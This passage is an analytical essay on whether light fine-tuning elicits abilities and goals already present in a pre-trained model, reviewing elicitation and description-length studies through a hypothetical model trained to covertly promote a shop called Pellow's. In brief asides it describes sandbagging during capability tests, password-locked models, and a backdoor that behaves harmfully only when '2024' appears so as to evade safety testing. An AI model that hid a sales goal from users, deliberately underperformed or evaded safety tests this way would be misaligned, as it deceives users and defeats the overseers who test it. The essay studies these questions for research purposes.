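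A developer can even get a base model to answer like an assistant without changing its weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, prompted base models with a general instruction and as few as three example answers in the style of a polite assistant. They called this prompt URIAL. On their 1,000 test instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat versions that the models' developers had fine-tuned.

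Lin and colleagues also looked at where fine-tuning changes an answer. They had a fine-tuned model write a reply, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token (a word or word fragment) given all the text before it. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens that fine-tuning had made much more likely were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which organise an answer, make it polite or begin a refusal.

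This is good evidence that the facts in an answer come from pre-training, but counting tokens is a poor way to look for a goal. When the Pellow's model explains the causes of the First World War, perhaps 95% of its answer is what the original model would have written. The other 5% is about the atlas, and it contains all the evidence of a goal. The method also makes the base model's predictions more likely to match, because at each position the base model sees the words that the fine-tuned model has already chosen. Once a reply begins "I'm sorry, but I", almost any model will continue with a refusal, so the tokens that follow count as unchanged, though the base model might never have begun a refusal itself.

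### What the critics measured

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to imply that a small number of examples brings a model to its best performance. They fine-tuned base models from three families on growing sets of examples, up to about 10,000, in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

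P ∝ D^(1/k)

where k is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If k were 3, for instance, eight times as many examples would double the accuracy. There are diminishing returns, but the curve doesn't go flat after the first few hundred examples.

They then sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. They also compared two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. On a test of school mathematics, the first got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with the prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the first model's answer 84.4% of the time. This casts doubt on the original evidence, since a judge can prefer an answer because it sounds like an assistant's.

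The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) calls the hypothesis wrong in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book he has kept revising into late 2026. With no other post-training, a base model rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems can learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and it then scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. He argues that this change is too large to be superficial. The share of computing used for such training is also growing. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of processor time on it for its R1 model, about 5% of what it had used for pre-training, and Lambert expects later models to use much more.

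Lambert accepts part of this view, however. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post on his site Interconnects, he argued that post-training mostly amplifies valuable behaviours of the base model, and that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviours "already latent in the pretraining dataset". The book restricts this claim to lighter post-training. The question of dormant goals also arises there, so his objection to the hypothesis is weakest in that case. But a model can be trained on examples of a behaviour without becoming disposed to it, just as it is trained on billions of people's opinions without holding them all.

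Lambert's two positions also show how hard it is to say when training has created an ability. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that researchers are too coarse when they tend to treat fine-tuning on examples as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. We can't tell from the training method alone whether the model already had an ability before training.

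Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of post-training from the rest. A language model's last step is to multiply its final activations by a matrix W, which gives a score for every possible next token. They kept everything before that step as it was in the base model and trained only an addition ΔW to the matrix, so that the scores became

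(W + ΔW) f(x)

where f(x) stands for the base model's final activations on the text x. They chose ΔW to bring the resulting predictions as close as possible to those of the developer's own chat version. Whatever the modified model gained, it gained by choosing words differently, without any change to how it processed the text.

With Llama 2 models, the new matrix removed all the unsafe and toxic answers in the tests, as full post-training had. On average, it recovered 78% of post-training's gain in truthfulness and 58% of its gain in school mathematics. In one example, the modified model worked through a bakery bill step by step but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model got the correct total, 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training also improves reasoning, which a change of wording can't supply.

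The safety result shows that the base model's activations already differed between harmful and harmless requests, at least in these tests, because ΔW can only use distinctions present in the final activations. ΔW linked that difference to words of refusal, and the link came from the chat model, whose developer had trained it to refuse. So even if refusing is a goal, the result shows only that the base model recognized harmful requests, not that it already had a motive to avoid harm.

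Training only the output end may also lead us to underestimate what a base model can easily do. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning changes the last layers most, but that these aren't the best layers to train. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on school mathematics with adapters only in its middle layers, and 28% with adapters in all of them. Training only the top fifth of the layers made it worse. So some of the mathematics that Chen and colleagues could not recover might have needed only a small change elsewhere in the network.

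### Measuring superficiality in bits

These arguments are hard to compare because one side counts examples, another counts parameters, and nobody has said how good a model must become to count as having had the ability already. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose a common unit, the length of the computer program one would have to write to make the model do the task well.

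In their framework, a task T has a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function S that rates an output for a given input. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The score of a program P is its average over inputs x drawn from the distribution:

score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

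The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min{len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ}

A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems with no outside help would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand English as well as do arithmetic. Now suppose that the program can use the weights θ of a language model without their counting towards its length. Write P_θ for a program with that access. The conditional complexity is

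C(T_δ | θ) = min{len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ}

and the information that the model contains about the task, at that level of performance, is the saving:

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

If the shortest program took a billion bits without the model and 5,000 with it, the model would contain nearly all of those billion bits. The saving can't exceed the length of the model's shortest description by more than a constant, because a program without access to the model could always include that description.

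A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that some program of at most b bits gets the model to performance δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that a pre-trained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest, for a fairly small b and a fairly high δ. They see no principled way to choose b and δ, so they plot the best performance they can reach at each program length.

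No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program. But any program that works puts an upper bound on it, just as finding a 12-kilometre route between two towns shows that the shortest route is at most 12 kilometres. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs, using the three approaches that earlier researchers had offered as separate evidence:

- A data program contains some training examples in compressed form. When it runs, it unpacks them and fine-tunes the model on them before answering any questions.
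- A parameter program contains the numbers of a trained adapter, such as a LoRA, and adds them to the model.
- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt, which it puts before each question.

The model itself does the compressing. Text to which it assigns a probability of 1 in 2^n takes about n bits to store, so examples that the model finds predictable cost very little. For adapters, the cost is usually 16 bits for each number. The length includes the short Python script that runs everything, but not the standard software libraries it calls, and not the work of finding a good program. (A related measure, excess description length, concerns how much a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data.)

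Some of the programs were remarkably short.

| Pre-trained model | Task | Length of program | Performance reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 on the BLEU scale, up from 22.63 |
| Olmo3-7B | School mathematics | 5 million bits | 67.6%, the best found |
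| SmolLM3-3B | School mathematics | 50 billion bits (about 6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, the best found |

Without adaptation, the three models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the mathematics problems. The program that raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2% is about as long as 90 words of plain text, and much of that is probably the script, since the script for prompting alone takes 3,704 bits. The rest is too short to teach a model arithmetic, so nearly everything Olmo3-32B needed for that score must already have been in its weights.

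SmolLM3's 50 billion bits are an upper bound that may be very loose, so they are weak evidence for the other side. The model has about three billion parameters, which take up about 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, so a program of that length can contain a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. In principle, a much shorter program could rebuild the same copy from the training set and the training recipe, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their largest training set at only about 30 million bits. The true complexity may therefore be more than a thousand times smaller than the bound.

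The same experiments with post-trained versions of the models gave different results. SmolLM3's best mathematics score rose to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference to either model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that pre-training makes strong performance possible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. They acknowledge that one reason for this is less interesting. The developers had included training data for the mathematics and instruction-following tests in post-training, so the models had already been trained on similar tasks.

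### Replies to the critics

On this account, Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert were right that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance, but wrong to treat this as a refutation. The definition includes the performance level δ, and a task can require little information at one level and much more at another. Olmo3-32B needs very little information to reach 72.2%, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not get it far beyond 78.4% even with their longest programs. They suggest that further improvement may take considerably more information.

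They also tried the output-layer method of Chen and colleagues on Olmo3-7B and found that it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. This isn't surprising, since in the smaller Llama 2 model ΔW has 32,000 rows, one for each token, and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers. A change can be shallow, affecting only the last step, and still take a lot of information to specify. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only when a single matrix at the end can extract it.

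This is a fair reply to Chen and colleagues, and the reply to the other critics is also reasonable, but the new version of the hypothesis makes a different claim. The original was about when a model learns its abilities, and the new version is about how short a program can be. A model can still learn an ability from a short program, because a program's length doesn't depend on how long it runs. For example, a few thousand bits are enough to tell a network to play chess against itself for a month and learn from the results. If the network started as a poor player and finished as a strong one, it would have acquired its skill during that month. The data programs also train the model each time they run, so a low task complexity doesn't rule out that the program teaches the model something.

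The extreme cases are still hard to explain away, because a prompt program changes no weights and a few hundred bits of prompt can't contain a method for solving word problems. So there is strong evidence that pre-training supplied most of what the model needed for moderate levels of ability. The evidence is weaker for peak performance, and weaker still for the results of heavy reinforcement learning.

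### The premise about motives

These experiments measured whether a model could solve problems, translate, follow instructions or give safe answers, not whether it had a goal before training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that they "adapt" models to tasks instead of "aligning" them, to avoid confusion with AI safety research, where alignment concerns what a system is trying to do. They keep "alignment" in the hypothesis's name only for historical reasons.

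Readers have confused the two senses. In the forum discussion *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, one participant doubts that simple fine-tuning or prompting could stop a model from ever giving harmful or deceptive answers. Another replies that the hypothesis was never about ensuring this. The reply is correct, and the hypothesis was never about where an assistant's motives came from either.

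To reach that conclusion, one would have to argue as follows:

1. A model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training selects the format in which it uses them.
2. An assistant's goals are either among those abilities or come ready-made with the format.
3. Therefore, the model learned the assistant's goals in pre-training.

The second step is the missing premise, and its first half is false. A model's skill at selling carpet cleaner doesn't show what its motive is, because a novelist or a consumer watchdog writing a guide to sales tricks would find the same skill just as useful.

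The second half is more plausible. A "format" might be a whole character. If a base model can write as a tutor who cares whether the pupil understands, then selecting the tutor's way of talking might also select the tutor's concern. Marks and colleagues come closest to defending this. They think post-training mostly refines a character the base model could already simulate. But refining a character could include giving it an aim it did not have. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* makes the stronger claim that the assistant inherits its values from fragments of many personas in the pre-training text, instead of acquiring them from scratch in post-training.

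That paper also reports an experiment testing whether it matters when a model is first exposed to its values. The experimenters used a generator to write short first-person reflections based on a written set of principles, and inserted them into about a tenth of the pre-training documents. One model with three billion parameters was trained on these reflections throughout pre-training, while another was trained on the same ones only near the end. Both then had identical post-training. Faced with new moral dilemmas, the first model ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the second favoured learning and creativity, as did models trained without any reflections. The first model also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the second. With smaller models and less training, the difference had been about 4 points.

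An assistant can get some of its values from pre-training, and models with different pre-training can still differ after identical post-training. But the experimenters had planted those values in about 51 million documents, so the result doesn't show that models learn goals from ordinary text. The benefits also shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the planted character, so post-training still had to attach that character to the assistant. The test for values compared the probabilities that a model assigned to two options, which shows a preference but not whether the model would look for another way to satisfy it if the first one failed.

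Other evidence is mixed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits in the model OLMo-3 after only 0.22% of its pre-training. Post-training changed how the traits were expressed but did not remove the directions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how text about AI systems affects models trained on it. It found, by contrast, that post-training removed most of the text's effect on traits such as narcissism. A defender of the premise could say that the traits were still there but masked. That would need separate evidence, and having a trait is in any case not the same as having a goal.

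The premise also becomes less plausible the more a developer relies on reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues leave open whether scaling up reinforcement learning could produce agency that doesn't belong to any persona. A model trained for months with rewards for finishing tasks might acquire aims that no character in its pre-training text had, even if every skill it used came from pre-training.

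Even if every goal an assistant can have belonged first to some character in the pre-training text, it would not follow that any of those goals was dormant in the assistant. The base model would have learned a shopkeeper's aims to predict what shopkeepers write, and, as with the fictional salesman, those aims need not have influenced the assistant before fine-tuning.

Refuting the premise would not rule out a dormant goal either. The company in Pellow's example started with a chat model that had already been through post-training, and the model's goal of winning customers, if it had one, could have come from there. Post-training can make an ability much easier to bring out than it was in the base model, and it might do the same for a goal. To find out, one would have to fine-tune the base model and each later version of it on the same 100 conversations, and see at which stage they became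 enough to bring out the goal.

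## Why does cheap fine-tuning prove more about abilities than about goals?

If a company fine-tuned each version of a model on the same 100 conversations, it would learn at what stage the model became easy to turn into a promoter of Pellow's. A similar result for a difficult skill, such as algebra, would be good evidence of when the model acquired it, because 100 conversations are far too few to teach the skill. The result is much weaker evidence about a goal, because 100 conversations are enough to give a model a goal it didn't already have.

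### Abilities that need very little training

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren, Somani and colleagues (2025) measured how few parameters they had to train to make a model good at a task. They took the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned copy, and checked how much of it they could close by training a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The share of the gap closed followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters rose, and this pattern held across kinds of task, model sizes and model families.

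Because the parameters were chosen at random, the choice carried no information about the task, so anything new the model learned had to be in their values. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. Nobody could explain how to solve a range of difficult problems in 200 characters, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Some of the improvement may have come from changes in the format of its answers, since a base model that knows an answer can still fail a test by rambling. In that case too, the model had the ability before training.

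A few examples can also be enough. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of open models, on just 29 chains of reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered a substantial part of the reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions became better at predicting this kind of text, apparently by learning its style, but their reasoning improved little or got worse.

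All three versions were trained on the same 29 examples, so something about the largest one must explain its success. It might already have been able to reason this way, or it might have learned more from each example. The experiment doesn't rule out that it learned more, but 29 examples are very few for learning to reason this way, so it seems more likely that the model already had the ability.

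Teaching a skill from scratch usually takes far more data. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples to teach chess to models with 28 million and 125 million parameters. These models were tiny by current standards, and a larger one might need fewer examples. Still, it would be very surprising if 29 examples were enough for a model that knew nothing about chess.

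If light fine-tuning succeeds, the ability was probably there, but failure doesn't show that it was absent. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists several reasons fine-tuning might fail to bring out an ability the model has. For example, the trainers' demonstrations might follow human methods when the model would do better with its own, or the model might deliberately underperform. Experimenters can study such failures in models whose abilities they have hidden on purpose, as in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

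### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Counting examples is a crude way to measure how much a model has learned, because one example can contain much more information than another. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a better measure, excess description length (EDL). EDL starts from the loss on each example, measured in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss is −log₂ p, so the loss is 1 bit when p is one half and 3 bits when p is one eighth.

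During the first pass through the training data, the experimenter records the loss on each example just before the model trains on it. Call this ℓᵢ for example i. After training has finished, the experimenter measures the average loss L on new examples of the same kind. For n training examples,

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Suppose the losses on four examples are 6, 3, 2 and 1 bits, and the finished model has an average loss of 1 bit on new examples. The EDL is then 5 + 2 + 1 + 0, or 8 bits.

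Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a story about Alice and Bob. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it, but the weights would take billions of bits to send. Bob already has the original model, the training program and all the questions in the training data, so Alice only needs to send the answers. She encodes each answer using the current model's predictions, which takes very few bits when the answer is unsurprising, and then both train their copies on it. The total length of her message is the sum of the first-pass losses. Some of that length comes from detail that even the finished model could not predict in new examples, so the formula subtracts L for each example. The remainder is the information the model absorbed and can reuse.

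If the answers are random, for instance, the expected EDL is zero however long training lasts, because nothing the model memorises helps it with new examples. EDL also depends on the training method, since a model that learns slowly has high losses for longer. Task complexity, by contrast, is the length of the shortest program that makes a model good at a task, so it does not depend on any particular training run.

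The most useful measure here is how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. When fine-tuning elicits an ability, EDL per example falls from the start, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement and each further example adds less. It can rise at first if fine-tuning is teaching the model a new ability.

A simplified model of learning shows why. Suppose that a skill consists of K separate ideas, that each training example illustrates one of them at random, and that the model learns an idea the first time it sees it. Learning an idea lowers the loss by Δ bits on later examples that use it. Donoway and colleagues show that, approximately,

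EDL / n = (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With a skill made up of 100 ideas, the first example helps the model with only one in a hundred new examples, so it contributes very little. Later examples build on the ideas already learned, and EDL per example rises until there are about 1.79 examples per idea, or 179 in this case. After that, most examples repeat what the model already knows.

Real models show a similar contrast. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that applies EDL to several model families, reports that when a model already had an ability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to unlock much of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked, to a comparable level, took orders of magnitude more information.

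The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what the model knew. In one that Donoway and colleagues summarise, researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication before the main training began. The main task then switched from the pattern typical of teaching to that of elicitation, and the amount of information at which small adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning dropped by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. EDL therefore tracked the presence of a skill that the researchers knew the model had.

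### How much one example can settle

It may seem strange that a single example could unlock anything substantial. Imagine a learner that knows 1,024 rules for answering yes-or-no questions and considers them all equally likely to be the right one. It then meets a question to which one rule answers "yes" and the other 1,023 answer "no". The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. If the correct answer turns out to be "yes", the loss is

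−log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits

and only one rule is left. From then on, the learner answers every question as that rule requires. Its final loss is zero, so the EDL from this one example is 10 bits.

Donoway and colleagues make a similar argument, which they call hypothesis collapse, but the conditions of their proposition are more restrictive than they suggest. It requires that exactly one rule predicts the correct answer and that every possible answer has the same number of rules predicting it. Both can hold only if each answer has exactly one rule, so there must be as many possible answers as rules. With 1,024 rules and only two possible answers, an even split would put 512 rules on each side. One correct answer would then eliminate half of the rules and provide 1 bit, so the learner would need ten such answers to find the right rule.

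So a yes-or-no answer can provide 10 bits only if it is very surprising, and on average it can't provide more than 1 bit. In the example above, the average is only about 0.01 bits, because the answer will nearly always be "no", which eliminates just one rule. Donoway and colleagues also write that the average information an answer gives about the rule can be large when the answer's own entropy is small, which is impossible.

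A trainer can choose surprising examples, though. An ordinary assistant asked about a birthday hardly ever steers the conversation to a shop that opened last month. Each of the Pellow's conversations is therefore very improbable for the original model, and a few of them could provide a lot of information about the kind of assistant the trainer wants.

Before the learner saw the answer, it treated all 1,024 rules alike. It was able to follow any of them, and that ability is real and valuable, but it doesn't favour the rule that was eventually selected. It would be odd to say afterwards that this rule had been dormant and the other 1,023 absent, since a different question and answer would have selected one of the others. Anyone who called the selected rule dormant would face Locke's objection to innate ideas.

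### A few examples can contain an aim

The sentence "Recommend Pellow's whenever you can" takes about 280 bits to store as plain text, roughly as much as 18 parameters at 16 bits each. A low-rank adapter with 65,536 numbers therefore has far more room than such a simple aim needs, as long as the model already has the concept of recommending. Even 100 parameters would be enough in principle, though training might not be able to store the aim in any particular 100. So the small size of the change is no reason to think the aim was present before fine-tuning.

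The training data support the same conclusion. An assistant recommends Pellow's in all 100 conversations, so the model could have learned that aim from them. But when the fine-tuned model explains the causes of the First World War and then recommends an atlas, its knowledge of history must have come from earlier training.

Redwood Research gives a similar warning about safety tests. Suppose a developer trains a model to evade safety testing by behaving harmfully only when "2024" appears in the prompt. The model might learn this easily, and Redwood Research thinks even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn it. Success would not show that GPT-2 already had a dormant goal triggered by "2024". Yet GPT-2 could hardly learn advanced mathematics from the same number of examples.

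The formula for EDL per example shows why the usual signs of elicitation don't help here. The formula was meant for skills with many parts. In the same simplified model, something with only one part takes Δ extra bits on the first example and none after that, so EDL per example is Δ/n. The table compares the two cases when Δ is 1 bit.

| Number of training examples | EDL per example, skill with 100 parts | EDL per example, rule with one part |
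|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 50 | 0.18 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 179 | 0.30 bits | 0.006 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.10 bits | 0.001 bits |

In both cases, training teaches the model something it did not already have. But for the one-part rule, EDL per example falls from the beginning and the total stays small, as it would for an ability the model already had. A simple aim could easily produce the same pattern. An experimenter who trained a model to promote Pellow's could not tell from this pattern whether the training had brought out an existing aim or taught a new one.

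Strictly speaking, the argument depends on how complicated the ability or goal is. Some abilities are simple enough for one example to supply, such as giving Pellow's telephone number, and some goals are complicated. Suppose that after the 100 conversations, every copy of the model also began to promote the same 40 other companies, none of which the conversations mentioned. Picking 40 companies from a list of 10,000 takes about 370 bits. The conversations didn't supply those bits, so they must have come from the original weights.

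Even that would be weaker evidence of a dormant goal than it seems. If all 40 companies belonged to the owner of Pellow's, the model might have already known who owned what and learned only the simple aim of helping the owner, so the complexity would be in its knowledge. The new aim would support dormancy only if it were complicated in a way that neither the examples nor the model's knowledge could explain.

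### Acting out an aim is an ability

To pursue sales across every topic, the model has to notice an opportunity, think of a suitable product and find a tactful way to mention it. The 100 conversations can't have taught it these abilities from scratch. But the model could have had them without any wish to promote a shop, so their presence doesn't show that the goal was dormant.

Language models can play the same role well or badly depending on the prompt. The forum post *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reported that GPT-3.5 chose markedly better chess moves when asked to predict the best next move in a game between strong players than in one between weak players. The model could imitate both kinds of player, so we don't need to suppose that it wanted to win only some of its games.

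Something similar can happen with a model's conversational behavior. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) scored models on whether they held back from giving advice. GPT-5 scored 5.91 by default, while comparable models scored between 8.0 and 8.9. When explicitly instructed to hold back, it scored 9.32. Because another AI model had done the scoring, the experimenters repeated the comparison with two judges from other developers, and the improvement was again significant.

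GPT-5 could therefore hold back but wasn't inclined to. If a handful of fine-tuning examples had produced the same improvement, someone might have concluded that the model had a dormant desire to be less pushy. The effect of the instruction shows that no such desire is needed to explain the improvement. A model that can behave in some way when instructed already has most of the ability that fine-tuning would require, and training then has to make that behaviour the default.

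When a model starts to pursue an aim after very little training, the elicitation experiments support the conclusion that it could already represent the aim and act like someone who had it. The Pellow's model could presumably have played a devoted employee of the shop on request. That ability does not show that it was already devoted to the shop, just as learning to play Iago in a week does not show that an actor was already treacherous.

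The boundary between abilities and motives is not perfectly clear. The Redwood Research post acknowledges that it has no precise way to distinguish skills from "propensities" and instead offers a practical definition, under which a capability evaluation gives an upper limit on how dangerous a model could be in a given setting. For someone who needs only that limit, it may not matter much whether cheap fine-tuning reveals a goal or creates one. If criminals can fine-tune a model, a goal they can add for a few dollars is about as worrying as one they can activate for the same price. The difference matters mainly for a model that nobody will fine-tune further.

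### How little speed reveals

It would still be useful if goals already in a model took hold faster than new ones. They might, but the difference could be very small. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose that fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The original model gives some weight to the possibility that the assistant in a conversation has a certain goal, and each training example is ten times likelier if the assistant has the goal than if it doesn't. Every example then multiplies the odds by ten:

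odds after n examples = starting odds × 10ⁿ

| Starting odds | After 5 examples | After 8 examples | Examples needed to reach 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 100 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | 5 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 10 | 100 to 1 | 8 |
| 1 to 1,000,000,000 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 | 11 |

The second goal starts with a thousand times less weight than the first, but it needs only three more examples to take hold. An observer who saw either goal take hold after a handful of conversations would therefore learn almost nothing about how strongly the model had favoured it beforehand. All three goals would be dominant long before the hundredth conversation.

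The table also shows how a steady process can look like an awakening. In the first row, the odds are 1 to 10 after two examples and 10 to 1 after four. The model goes from showing the goal about 9% of the time to about 91%, though each example multiplies the odds by the same factor of ten.

Real fine-tuning isn't exactly Bayesian. A hundred similar conversations also repeat much of the same evidence, so their effects would not multiply so neatly. But the basic arithmetic doesn't depend on this particular story. Li and Liu derive a closely related result for reinforcement learning that rewards good responses and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If a and b are two possible responses, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then the ideal outcome of training satisfies

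log(new odds of a over b) = log(original odds) + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

Training adds to the logarithm of a response's odds, so a very improbable response can overtake a common one once its reward advantage is large enough. Li and Liu point out that this can make a change in behaviour seem sudden.

Speed also depends on the choice of examples. If someone asks where to buy carpet cleaner, even a neutral assistant might suggest Pellow's, so that example is weak evidence of a goal. Bringing up Pellow's in reply to a question about a funeral is much harder to explain without one. If each example is a hundred times as likely with the goal as without it, instead of ten times, a goal with starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 reaches 100 to 1 after four examples. It would then take hold sooner than the goal that began at 1 to 1,000 and had weaker examples.

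A dormant goal might sometimes even take longer to appear than an absent one. If a developer had trained the model hard to suppress a goal, further training would first have to overcome that suppression. The model could learn a new goal more quickly if no earlier training opposed it.

Treating the starting weight as a degree of having the goal would make the dormancy reading true too easily. Li and Liu note that a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to a vast range of texts, including ones it would never produce in practice. They therefore ask what a model can practically produce with limited resources, such as a fixed number of attempts. This is a sensible test for abilities, but applied to goals it would count a model as having any goal that it would act out once in a thousand attempts. Examining those rare attempts would be more informative. If the original model occasionally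 promoted a shop, one could check whether it kept looking for other ways to do so when the user objected, or mentioned the shop once and moved on.

### Comparing one goal with another

If the speed at which one goal takes hold reveals so little, a researcher has to compare goals. When one goal needs five conversations and another needs eight, with equally informative examples, their starting points would differ by a factor of a thousand under the assumptions above. The difference of three conversations therefore measures something in the original model.

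Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) made such a comparison for facts. They fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters to match medical terms with their official identifiers. Before training, they sampled the model's answers repeatedly to find identifiers that it produced sometimes but not reliably, which they call latent knowledge. They then recorded when the model learned each identifier over 20 passes through the data. At any given stage, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a given latent fact next as a given fact that had not been latent. For one of the two sets of terms, the model's accuracy rose from 2.8% to 71.9%.

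The advantages of this design are that all the facts had the same format and similar complexity, the training was the same for all of them, and the researchers decided which ones were latent before they saw how fast the model learned them. The result also shows how modest the effect can be when an example contains the whole answer. A factor of 2.6 is clear across hundreds of facts, but it would be poor evidence about any single fact, because the model also learned many that had shown no sign of being latent. The same may be true of goals that a few conversations can convey.

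The test suggested by Leibniz's marble, which compares how readily copies of one model take up different goals, could follow the same design. Researchers would repeat every run with the examples in a different order, and they would need to choose goals that are equally complicated. To check that the goals match, they could find the shortest prompt that gets a copy without the fine-tuning to pursue each one competently, since a goal that takes a paragraph to explain will also take more training than one that takes six words.

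The goals should also be equally familiar. A model's training data contains many salespeople but very few people who try to get others to buy an odd number of items. If the model learns the sales goal faster, that may be only because sales talk is easier for it to predict. The researcher could measure this by asking the model, before fine-tuning, to write dialogue for a character with each goal and comparing how well it does. Finally, the two sets of conversations should be about equally unlikely to come from an assistant without the goal, and the model's earlier training should not discourage one goal more than the other.

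EDL would be a better measure than the number of conversations, but a goal that affects a smaller share of the words would have a lower EDL for that reason alone. When the Pellow's model answers a question about history, only about 5% of the words may have anything to do with the shop. If learning the aim saves 2 bits on each of those words and nothing elsewhere, the average saving is 0.1 bits per word. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that reflects the ability in question, and a researcher could likewise count only the words that reflect the goal. EDL would still measure how well the model predicts those words, not whether it had acquired a goal or a habit.

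Suppose someone did all this and found that the model learned to promote shops from a tenth of the information it needed for any comparable goal. A defender of dormancy could fairly argue that the difference must come from the model, since the goals were equally simple and familiar and the examples were equally informative. The defender would conclude that something in the model's weights had favoured promoting shops all along, and that the training only made this visible.

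I think most of this reply is right, and it is the best argument for dormancy that cheap fine-tuning can provide.

A large difference of this kind would reveal a standing bias, a lasting property of the weights that existed before the fine-tuning and helps explain its result. It would be like one of Leibniz's veins in the marble. It would also help developers predict which goals a model might pick up by accident from careless training.

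But a model can be biased towards acquiring a goal without having it. In the invented example, a bias of a thousand to one for one goal over another means the trainer has to supply about 10 fewer bits of information, which is enough to single out one goal from a thousand. The original model could have this bias and still give every customer impartial advice, without any internal search for ways to increase sales. In the terms used earlier, it would have a strong and specific readiness to acquire the goal.

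The bias could also arise simply because assistants already recommend products when people ask for them. Promoting a shop may therefore need a smaller change in behaviour than promoting, say, silence. Matching the goals for complexity and familiarity would not remove that difference.

The case for dormancy would be stronger if the bias already affected the original model's choices. A researcher could give the model choices between two options that were equally good for the user, where only one helped a shop. If it consistently chose that option, it would have at least a weak preference before any fine-tuning. If it also found another way to help the shop when the first was blocked, that preference would begin to meet the definition of a goal. This evidence would come from the original model's choices, so it wouldn't depend on how quickly the fine-tuned copies learned.

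## Does emergent misalignment show that bad aims were there before fine-tuning?

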